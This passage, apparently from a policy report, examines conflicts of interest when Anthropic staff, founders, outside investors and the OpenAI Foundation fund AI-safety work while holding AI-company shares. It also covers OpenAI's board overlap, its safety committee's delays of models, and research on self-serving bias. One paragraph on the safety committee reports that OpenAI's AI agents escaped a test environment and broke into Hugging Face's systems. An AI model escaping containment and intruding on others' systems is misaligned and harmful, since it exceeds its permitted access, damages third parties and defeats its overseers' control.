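
The founders' pledges are the largest and least certain item. In the S-1, Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided the timing, amounts or recipients. They could give through charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles. One of the seven pledges is Daniela Amodei's, which Karnofsky described as a non-binding family commitment.

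The value of these pledges has risen quickly, although no founder has promised more shares. In March 2026, Transformer calculated that the pledges would be worth $37.8 billion at Anthropic's valuation then. Eight months later, they were worth $112 billion at the listing price. Someone who is comfortable promising 80 per cent of a few billion dollars may feel differently about promising 80 per cent of $20 billion, although the 20 per cent they keep would also be worth much more.

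There is some historical reason to doubt that the founders will give away as much as they have pledged. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to "empty the safe". The founders are more credible than most. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have both publicly pledged to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, and Amodei presents the larger pledge as an answer to the danger of extreme concentrations of wealth. He and his colleagues have also repeated the larger pledge in public often enough that backing out would be embarrassing. But they would face no other penalty, so when judging conflicts of interest, the founders should be counted as owning all of their shares until they give them up.

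They will have to wait longer than their staff to do that. Their lock-up ends 365 days after the prospectus or when third-quarter 2027 results are released, whichever comes first, though some shares can be sold after about 180 days.

Anthropic's founders also have a reason not to give away all their shares. Sataua explains that a founder keeps her vote on the special controlling share only while she owns at least 2 per cent of the ordinary shares she held at the listing. She therefore could not give up her whole financial stake in the company without losing that vote.

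### The Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would put 5 per cent of its shares into the Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. Its board may add another 2 per cent of the company for every 50 per cent rise in value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 listing price, which would make the next threshold $124.50.

This rule gives the fund an unusually strong interest in the share price. If the price rose from $83 to $124.50 and the board added the 2 per cent, the fund would have about 1.4 times as many shares, each worth 1.5 times as much:

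1.4 × 1.5 = 2.1

A 50 per cent rise in Anthropic's value would thus more than double the fund. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* points out that the extra shares are at the board's discretion. In October, Anthropic had not said how it would calculate later thresholds or whether there was a ceiling.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over an ordinary charity so that it could make direct payments to groups of people, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI, as well as donations to nonprofits. A US private foundation must generally pay out about 5 per cent of its assets a year and list its grants in a public tax return, but these requirements do not apply to a company's own subsidiary.

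Oversight therefore falls to Anthropic's board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares, now chooses four of the seven directors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This is a safeguard, but it is weaker than it looks if thezvi is right that the founders and employees, whose pledged shares are at stake, can together overrule the trust.

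Anthropic has promised to say more about the fund's governance in the coming months and to publish a report on its progress towards its mission, according to Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, it must already report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years. Such a report can be quite general, and neither commitment clearly obliges Anthropic to name every recipient.

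The fund has probably not made any grants. When Anthropic announced it, the company described $200 million for studying AI's effects on workers as already committed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* also calls that money previously announced, although UA.News describes it as the fund's first commitment. In November Anthropic pledged $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, starting with $500,000 for a food bank, a shelter and two other local causes. A spokesperson said that gift did not come from the fund.

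For AI safety, the fund's purposes matter more than its size. Anthropic has ruled out using its equity for lobbying or political contributions, and the examples it gives concern jobs and general charity. If the fund keeps to purposes like these, it will have little to do with the scrutiny of AI developers. But if it starts paying evaluators, the conflict of interest will be direct, because Anthropic itself will be paying the people who examine it.

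### Tallinn, FTX and other investors

Some of Anthropic's outside investors were funding safety work long before its employees became rich. Jaan Tallinn, who led the company's first large round in 2021, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He supplies most of the money for the fund's main grant rounds, in which several recommenders judge how much good each applicant could do with more money and an algorithm combines their judgements into a proposed list of grants. The recommenders have no obvious reason to protect his investments, so this process makes his shares somewhat less likely to influence his grants, although the recommenders are still advising him.

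Tallinn has also supported a policy that could have cost him money. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A pause would have been costly for a young company that planned to train larger models, so his signature is better evidence of independence than a general assurance would be. However, it is one case, and Tallinn, who was already rich from Skype, can more easily afford to lose an investment than an engineer whose savings are nearly all in one stock.

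FTX was the other early investor with a large interest in safety. It invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, while its charitable arm, the Future Fund, was making grants for work on AI risk. FTX went bankrupt that November. Charities lost grants they had expected, and some faced demands to return earlier ones. The conflict ended when the bankruptcy estate sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay FTX's creditors.

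The collapse of FTX still affects how charities think about Anthropic money. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, argued to Transformer that the risks differ, because employees earned their shares legitimately and creditors could not claw back donations even if the whole industry collapsed. He is right about gifts that charities have already received, but a charity that hires staff because of a pledge could still run short of money if the share price halves before the donor pays.

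The overlap extends beyond people who worry about catastrophe. In *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I.*, a 2024 article in Observer, leaders of the Ford Foundation and the Omidyar Network announced that their foundations had bought Anthropic shares alongside the Nathan Cummings Foundation. Ford also supports organisations such as the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful uses of AI, and Omidyar funds Humane Intelligence, which works with companies on the safety of their products. Both foundations therefore had an institutional conflict much like the one Good Ventures may have, although the article disclosed both the shares and the grants.

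### Employees as funders of scrutiny

The most serious concern about these donations is that Anthropic's employees could become the main funders of the groups that are supposed to check on Anthropic. The company's February 2026 safety policy calls for independent bodies to review developers' safety claims and says they must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has acknowledged the difficulty, writing that many Anthropic employees belong socially to the AI-safety community and "could be a major source of donations" to possible reviewers. Some evaluators refuse such donations because of this conflict of interest.

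Donations can favour Anthropic without anyone directing them to, because donors who share an employer also share colleagues, sources of information and a financial interest. Many of them will see a project that tests models so that companies can release them safely as sensible charity, and a campaign to stop Anthropic from training models as misguided. They may be sincere, and they may even be right. If enough of them give accordingly, groups that want stricter limits will grow more slowly than the rest, and researchers looking for work will notice which groups are hiring. One commenter quoted by Transformer predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". The outlet thought that PauseAI, Evitable and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, all critical of the race to build more powerful AI, would probably get little.

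Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that Anthropic's huge financial rewards could make it harder to keep people who are committed to its mission. According to Fortune (2026), interviewers now ask job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous website that he had admitted he would not be happy. One anonymous anecdote is weak evidence about the staff in general, but most people with a large stake would feel the same way, and a donor could too.

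Anthropic's employees, however, decide individually where to donate. The company had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, so if half took part in the matching programme, some 2,600 people would be making their own decisions. They include critics of the company's policies, and a few wealthy dissenters would be enough to sustain a small campaign group. An evaluator with fifty such donors could survive losing ten of them after publishing a damaging report, but one that relied on a single foundation would be less sure of surviving.

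This reply has some force, but the money is much more concentrated than the headcount. TechCrunch's estimates allow a rough check. Let *a* be the stock, in billions of dollars, pledged by employees who get the 3-to-1 match, and *b* the stock pledged by those who get 1-to-1:

a + b = 23

3a + b = 53

The solution is a = 15 and b = 8. With the matches included, longer-serving employees would direct $60 billion and newer ones $16 billion, so the first group would control nearly four-fifths of the total. Anthropic had only a little over 800 employees at the time of the 2025 share sale, so the longer-serving group probably numbers in the hundreds. If the seven founders keep their word, they will give more than all the other employees and the matches combined.

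A larger number of donors also does less to remove a bias they all share. One engineer's unusual enthusiasm for a particular research method may offset another's enthusiasm for a different one, but their common interest in Anthropic's success does not cancel out in this way.

Much of the money will go to causes with no bearing on Anthropic, and a donor's shares create no serious conflict when she is choosing, for example, between malaria nets and cash transfers. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global-health charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for such work. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing to expand. Cameron Meyer Shorb of the Wild Animal Initiative expects "quite a bit" of new support for animals, though he said he had so far connected with only a couple of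 Anthropic employees. At least one founder plans to give to a federal savings programme for children, according to the US Treasury Secretary.

The proportion that will go to these causes is unknown. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that organisations linked to effective altruism and AI-safety research would be the likely beneficiaries. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, covers global health and animal welfare as well as AI, so that forecast doesn't show how the money would be divided among causes. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one of the movement's conferences in San Francisco in early 2026, which was more than twice as many as from four of the company's main rivals combined but a tiny fraction of Anthropic's staff.

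Even a small proportion could transform AI safety, however. The employees' pledges and matches are worth about $69 billion at $87.64 a share. A tenth of that, spent on AI safety over ten years, would be about $690 million a year, roughly what Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes in an average year since 2014. Anthropic's staff could therefore be the largest funders of the people who study Anthropic's risks, even if the other nine-tenths went to health and animals.

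Newly rich employees with demanding jobs are unlikely to assess hundreds of proposals themselves, so much would depend on the few organisations that offer to do it for them, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. Shorb thinks a charity's relationships with these advisers may matter more than its relationships with donors. An adviser with no shares in Anthropic could correct for its clients' bias by recommending groups they would not have chosen. But it has to keep its clients, who can take their money elsewhere if they dislike its recommendations.

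Outsiders will find it hard to tell which of these things is happening. Organisations that run donor-advised funds publish their grants but do not have to name the donor who recommended each one, so a grant funded by donated Anthropic stock may look the same as any other.

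## The OpenAI Foundation as owner, overseer and grantmaker

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, already owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI's business, whereas most of the Anthropic stock meant for charity still belongs to individuals or to Anthropic. The Foundation also appoints OpenAI's directors, and it has a committee that can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. It gives grants too, some of them for work on the dangers of AI. The Foundation therefore has to supervise OpenAI, and decide whether to fund outside work that could help or hurt OpenAI, while its wealth depends on OpenAI's share price.

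This arrangement grew out of OpenAI's need for investors. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2019 it had raised only $130 million of the $1 billion it wanted, nonprofit law specialist Rose Chan Loui told Rob Wiblin in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* (2024). It then set up a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled, with capped returns for investors. In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control, but it dropped the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. On 28 October 2025 it completed a different restructuring, which it calls a recapitalisation, and the nonprofit kept control.

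### What the Foundation owns and controls

The Foundation received 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. It has the same mission as the Foundation, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

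The Foundation also holds a warrant, which is a right to buy shares later at a set price. It gives the Foundation extra shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and the number rises with the price above that level. The value of the Foundation's 26 per cent stake implied that OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025. Even if OpenAI issued no new shares, it would have to be worth more than about $5 trillion before the Foundation gained anything from the warrant.

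According to the Foundation's first tax filing since the deal, it had $140.2 billion in equity at the end of 2025 and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, presumably the warrant. It had started the year with about $14 million. The New York Times obtained the filing, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's findings.

The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of stock, Class N, not its 26 per cent stake. While it holds the Class N shares, it alone can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, though perhaps not alone. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described both powers as exclusive, but the agreement with California uses the word "sole" only for appointments. The Foundation could apparently sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board,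 which matters for proposals to diversify its endowment.

Some critics think the nonprofit gave up too much. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, it had previously held most of the rights to OpenAI's future profits and stronger powers of control. The critics may be right, but those profit rights had produced almost no money to spend. The price of the nonprofit's new shares changes with every funding round, so its financial interest in OpenAI became much more visible and immediate.

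### Where the three roles conflict

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. That month the Foundation also said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. If its stake were still 26 per cent, a 1 per cent fall in the company's value would cost it more than twice that budget:

0.26 × $852 billion ≈ $222 billion

0.01 × $222 billion ≈ $2.2 billion

New shares probably reduced the Foundation's percentage stake in OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose reports come from staff of the advocacy groups Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, calculated that the stake would be 22.3 per cent, or about $190 billion, if all the money raised in March bought new shares. A 1 per cent fall in the stake's value would cost the Foundation $1.9 billion. By December OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion,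 according to Denar's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, a Macedonian summary of press reports. At that valuation, a 22.3 per cent stake would be worth about $279 billion, and 1 per cent of that would cover nearly three years of grants at the planned rate.

The Foundation's roles as owner and overseer conflict most obviously when a model is ready for release but may be dangerous. If a delay reduced the value of a $190 billion stake by 5 per cent, the Foundation would lose $9.5 billion. An overseer who cared only about safety would ignore that loss, but an owner could not, and an owner who planned to spend the money on curing diseases might feel a duty to consider it.

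An even harder case comes from OpenAI's Charter, which commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping another safety-conscious project that shares its values if that project comes close to building AGI first. Keeping that promise could serve the Foundation's mission but wipe out much of its endowment.

As a grantmaker, the Foundation faces the same problem as the hypothetical foundation that considered funding an investigation of a developer whose shares it owned. Its stake in OpenAI might also influence how it chooses among useful grants. For example, a project that helps charities adopt AI is more likely to increase demand for products like OpenAI's than one that studies whether charities should adopt it. A large owner also has a reason to delay selling shares to pay for grants if it expects the price to rise.

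The Foundation's roles as overseer and grantmaker would conflict even if it owned no stake in OpenAI. If it paid an outside group to review OpenAI's safety practices, the group might find serious failings. The Foundation's own safety committee should have caught those failings, so the review would expose mistakes made by the same people who approved the grant.

### What the attorneys general required

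OpenAI's promises to California and Delaware appear in separate documents. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is fuller than the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits under state law, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Her office hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser to examine the deal.

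The most important promise is that the company's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The Foundation is a stockholder, so the rule should stop a director from defending a risky release by arguing that the profits would pay for medical research.

The rule has two weaknesses. Outsiders cannot see a director's reasons, and a director who wants to release a model can usually argue that the mission favours it, for example because a less careful rival would otherwise get ahead. The public also does not know how OpenAI defines "safety and security". Testing a model for its ability to make weapons clearly counts, but a military contract or a decision to spend less on safety staff might not.

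The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee must enforce much of this. It reviews how the company develops and deploys its models, and it can require changes or halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. California also required a contract that gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.

Other promises protect the Foundation's control. The company needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell most of its assets or give other shareholders a vote in electing directors. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to weaker Class N rights. OpenAI must reimburse California for experts the state hires to review such a change, so a lack of public money should not prevent a proper review.

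California also addressed conflicts of interest more directly. Most of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no interests that could compromise their judgement. The company's board decides which directors qualify. People who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, so that they serve the mission rather than private interests. Outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer provide this training, so directors learn when to overrule the company partly from one of its employees.

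The company must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. It had not published one by September 2026, when the first was nearly due.

The attorneys general put a firewall around safety decisions but not around grantmaking, which got much less attention. The California memorandum sets no minimum for the Foundation's spending and does not separate the people who choose grants from those who manage or oversee the company. The Foundation's directors owe a general duty to the mission, but the memorandum does not expressly forbid them from considering OpenAI's share price when they decide what to fund.

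### The two boards

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation had eight directors: Bret Taylor (chair), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter also joined the company's board. Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, can attend the company's board meetings and see its papers but cannot vote.

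OpenAI justified the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance and keep the mission and commercial success aligned. The argument has some merit, because directors who attend the company's meetings know far more about it than outsiders who see only the papers it sends them. But the overlap also means that nearly all the Foundation directors who review a decision by the company's board helped make it.

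OpenAI promised to slightly reduce the overlap between the two boards within a year. At first it seemed to make little progress. In July 2026 it appointed David Vélez, who runs the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, to both boards. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the safety committee, but would only be an observer on the company's board. Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

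Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's version of the promise but may not satisfy California's. Delaware required at least two Foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, to stay off the company's board. Kolter and Christiano meet that requirement, and Christiano joined seven weeks before the deadline. California required "at least one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit), in addition to Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI said a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means a director who was already serving in October 2025, Christiano does not count. Not For Private Gain found in September that no such director had left the company's board.

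OpenAI has therefore kept the promise in the Delaware version, and arguably in the California one. In practice the newcomer may be better, because a director who had spent years on the company's board would have found it harder to review its decisions without preconceptions.

Christiano has also been unusually blunt about the risks of AI, which suggests he is not trying to protect OpenAI's share price. In a statement on the day of his appointment, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour they could verify.

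A critic who had also once been affiliated with OpenAI replied to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, the copy of the statement on the forum LessWrong. The critic argued that such affiliations had led safety researchers, including the critic and the statement's author, to behave with less integrity. This concern is about loyalty and candour rather than money, so it could apply even to a director who owns no shares.

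### What the directors own

OpenAI describes every director in its October 2025 list except Altman as independent. But its account of who owns the company does not give each director's holdings, so it is unclear how many of them, if any, own OpenAI shares. A stock-market listing should settle this, since a US prospectus has to disclose directors' holdings, as Anthropic's did for Daniela Amodei. OpenAI's chief financial officer has told employees that the company will be public in 2027 or sooner.

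More is known about the directors' other business interests, though mainly through critics. Not For Private Gain counted ten directors just before Christiano's appointment and found commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for six:

| Director | Tie |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
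| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |

Most of these ties are not stakes in OpenAI. A customer wants good models at low prices, and low prices may hurt OpenAI's shareholders. But a customer also wants new models soon and without interruption, so Taylor or D'Angelo could lose from a delayed release even if he owned no shares. Ogunlesi's firm gains if AI companies in general keep building data centres. Each tie is fairly modest, but their number is a larger problem, because a committee or board cannot easily pass a decision to its unconflicted members when more than half have an interest in it.

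The campaign rated OpenAI as potentially in breach of the promise that most directors would be independent. That seems too strong on this evidence. Altman is the only director who works for the company, and the agreement lets the company's board judge directors' other interests. That clause is a weakness in the agreement, but there is no known violation of it.

### How the safety committee has used its powers

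When the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The nonprofit's board did try to assert itself in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. But he soon returned, and only D'Angelo stayed on the board out of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him. The episode gives Weissman's point some support.

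Better evidence of control came in May 2026, when Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said the committee had also held up other models by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

Delays cost an AI developer money, so this is evidence that an overseer with a huge stake can act against its short-term financial interest. The evidence would be stronger if the public knew which models were delayed and for how long, because a week's delay to a minor release would cost almost nothing. The company may not have resisted because it respects the committee, or because the committee has not yet asked for anything that would hurt the company much.

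The committee's role in OpenAI's worst known safety failure is less clear. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI staff had noticed suspicious activity in June but decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation, but has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee failed, the company did not inform it, or its part-time members could not keep up.

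They may not have enough help. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and by September it had no chief executive and no publicly known staff dedicated to overseeing the company, according to Not For Private Gain. Under the California agreement, the company must provide the Foundation with people and resources free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree about how much it needs. But staff borrowed from the company have careers there, and many probably have shares. Investigators whose pay did not depend on the company would protect the committee better.

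Taylor, who chairs both boards, said at the trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that does AI research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may not have meant to deny the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company. But if he thinks of the Foundation mainly as a source of grants, he may not be inclined to build up its capacity for oversight.

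### What the Foundation has funded

The nonprofit gave little before the restructuring. Its grants came to $7.5 million in 2024, according to a Bloomberg figure in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Since then it has announced much larger sums:

| Date | Amount | Purpose or recipients | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $25 billion | Health, and technical work on AI resilience | Commitment without a published timetable |
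| December 2025 | $40.5 million | More than 200 community nonprofits | Unrestricted grants |
| March 2026 | At least $1 billion | Health, jobs, AI resilience and communities | Planned spending over the next year |
| October 2026 | $50 million | 163 community, arts and journalism nonprofits | Unrestricted grants |

These figures overlap and should not be added together, since the March plan is probably an early part of the $25 billion commitment. By December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news item on the tax filing. It had therefore approved enough grants to meet its target but had not yet paid out that much.

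Recipients of the $40.5 million round included churches, food banks and after-school programmes, most with little connection to AI, according to Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world’s richest charities. Now what?* (2026). The round raised an awkward question about influence because several recipients also belonged to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations that had fought OpenAI's attempts to weaken nonprofit control. Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity, one of the coalition's leaders, has asked whether the Foundation is a real foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

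The timing at least permits the cynical reading that the grants were an attempt to quiet the critics. Taylor invited applications on 11 September 2025, in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, while the attorneys general were still reviewing the deal that the coalition opposed. But the money arrived in December, after the attorneys general had approved the deal, and it came with few conditions.

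PICO California, a network of faith and community groups in the coalition, was chosen for $450,000 in general support. Its director told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant carried no limits on advocacy beyond the usual ones for charities, and that PICO would stay active in the coalition. The grant doesn't seem to have silenced PICO. Other recipients may be more cautious about criticizing a funder that could give them far more later, and nobody has compared what they said about OpenAI before and after their grants.

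Meanwhile, OpenAI was sending subpoenas to several of its nonprofit critics, including the San Francisco Foundation, a member of the coalition. It wanted records of their funding and organising, and evidence of links to Musk, who later lost his lawsuit. Nonprofit leaders saw the subpoenas as intimidation. Since the Foundation controls the company, a charity could receive a letter about a grant and a subpoena from what looks like the same organisation.

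The October 2026 grants went to groups in 35 states and Washington, DC. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), recipients may choose any AI tools or none. That removes the most direct conflict, in which a charity's grants return to the company as payments for its products. The grants still help organisations explore uses for AI, which probably helps the industry a little even if recipients choose a competitor's tools.

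OpenAI the company gives money separately from the Foundation, in much smaller amounts. In late 2025 it offered $2 million for research into AI's harms. Some critics called this "grantwashing" because it could tie researchers to the company without addressing the largest risks. In February 2026 the company announced $7.5 million for an international project alongside other technology companies. The Foundation also did not provide the $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave to a political group. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) describes it as a personal donation.

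The Foundation's spending can also benefit OpenAI by replacing the company's own. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute as companies. If OpenAI would otherwise have paid from its own funds, the Foundation's contribution saved the company's other shareholders money. Not For Private Gain raised this possibility but did not show that the company would have paid.

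### Whether any of the money pays for scrutiny

None of the grants that the Foundation has described in detail pays anyone to test OpenAI's models or investigate the company. Unrestricted grants to coalition members come closest, since the members can spend the money on campaigning. A local newspaper could also spend its grant on reporting about OpenAI. But general support for organisations that sometimes criticise the company is very different from giving an evaluator $3 million to examine OpenAI's most advanced model.

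One would expect such a grant to come from the AI-resilience programme, which is headed by Wojciech Zaremba, a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI. He knows the technology and the people well, which should help him choose good technical projects. He has probably also earned OpenAI shares during his years at the company. If he still holds them, he has a personal conflict of interest in addition to the Foundation's institutional one, and would be a poor choice to decide whether to fund an investigation of OpenAI.

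The programme's stated purpose also directs attention away from scrutiny of AI developers. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, compared AI resilience to the cybersecurity industry that protects power grids, hospitals and banks on the internet. Such work could prevent serious harm, and a funder with no shares might well choose it. But it treats powerful AI as something society must prepare for, and does not address whether a particular company should be building it, or building it more slowly.

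A full list of the resilience grants would help show whether this emphasis affects who gets money. The Foundation's tax filing for 2026 should name its larger American grantees, but it will probably not appear until late 2027, and it will not list groups that asked for money and got none.

### The rules for private foundations

Most large grantmakers are private foundations, and the US rules for these would greatly change the OpenAI Foundation if they applied to it. A private foundation must make the annual payout of about 5 per cent, and it and its insiders together may normally hold no more than 20 per cent of any company's voting stock. A ban on self-dealing also prohibits most sales, loans and other transactions with its managers, its large donors, their families and businesses they control, even at a fair price.

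Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out, and none of these rules binds it as long as it keeps that status. Lawmakers put fewer restrictions on public charities because they usually depend on many donors or serve the public directly, so more people have a reason to watch them. That reasoning fits a hospital or a university much better than a charity with nearly all its wealth in one company. Public charities have no general minimum payout or limit on business holdings. They may do business with insiders at a fair price, and penalties apply when an insider gets more than the deal is worth.

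The payout rule would make the largest immediate difference. Five per cent of $167 billion is about $8.4 billion a year, compared with the $1 billion the Foundation planned. Don Howard of the James Irvine Foundation called its first grants "embarrassingly small", but most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth was in unlisted shares that it could not easily sell, and a new organisation would struggle to spend $8 billion well in its first year.

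The limit on business holdings would create a harder problem. The Foundation holds all the stock that elects OpenAI's directors, far more than a private foundation could normally keep. The limit would force it to give up most of its votes. That would reduce its conflict of interest but also end the nonprofit control that the attorneys general had fought to preserve.

The self-dealing ban might stop some contracts between the Foundation and its directors' companies, but it would not require the Foundation to fund OpenAI's critics or stop it from preferring grants that happen to benefit AI companies.

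### OpenAI's case and the critics' answer

OpenAI presents the Foundation's financial interest as an advantage. Taylor says the nonprofit's stake will be worth more if OpenAI succeeds, and that the nonprofit will spend that wealth on charitable work. The company also needs enormous sums to build advanced AI, and investors would not provide them if the nonprofit could take most of the profits. Without that money, the company could fail and leave the nonprofit too poor to do much for humanity.

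Part of this argument is hard to deny. Even Wiblin and Chan Loui, who criticized OpenAI's earlier plan, agreed that OpenAI could not have kept up on donations alone. When it comes to funding medical research, the interests of the company and the charity mostly coincide, because a higher share price means more research.

They coincide much less on safety, where the Foundation may have to choose between the mission and the company's success. Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, told Vox that the Foundation and company are "never going to make a decision that is bad for the company". Kolter's testimony about delayed models is evidence against "never", though Bracy may still be right about decisions that would cost OpenAI a lot.

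Some observers compare the OpenAI Foundation to Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the maker of widely used diabetes and weight-loss drugs and gives away part of the profits. Critics reply that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and a long record of large, predictable grants. They prefer a comparison with California's nonprofit health insurers, which became for-profit companies in the 1990s. The insurers' charitable assets went to new foundations with separate boards, such as the California Endowment.

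Those foundations had less reason to protect the insurers, but also no power to run them. Chan Loui thought money could hardly make up for a similar separation at OpenAI, because the nonprofit could guide the company's work directly only from inside it. The Danish example suggests a way to keep that power without having almost the same people on both boards. OpenAI's Foundation could appoint directors to its own board who do not sit on the company's, as it has done with Christiano, until they are the majority.

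## What is known about how financial interests distort judgement

Critics of Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation can rarely show that a stake changed a particular grant. They usually rely on a general argument about how people think, which goes roughly as follows:

1. People with a stake in a conclusion read ambiguous evidence in its favour.
2. They do so without noticing.
3. Grantmaking on AI risk rests on ambiguous evidence.
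4. So stakes in AI developers bias grants.

Psychologists have tested the claims about stakes and self-awareness on students, doctors and auditors, and mostly found support for them. Few people would dispute the claim about AI grants. The conclusion is less certain because it depends on a foundation that owns shares being enough like an auditor with a client.

### Reading evidence with a side to defend

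Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues ran the best-known experiment in 1995. They gave pairs of people the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One person played the motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Before negotiating, each guessed what a real judge had awarded and earned a dollar if the guess was within $5,000, as Autor explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006).

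Some participants learned their role before reading the testimony and others only afterwards. Both groups had the same reasons to bargain hard, so they differed only in whether they had a side to defend while reading the evidence. Participants who learned their role first were less likely to settle. Across this series of experiments, the motorcyclists' guesses at the award were on average almost twice the drivers', according to Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff's *Creating Convergence* (1997).

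Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and again found fewer settlements among people who knew their role early. But the effect was much smaller, and their Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still called the replication successful, which seems generous. The bias probably exists, but it may change what people do much less than the original experiment suggested.

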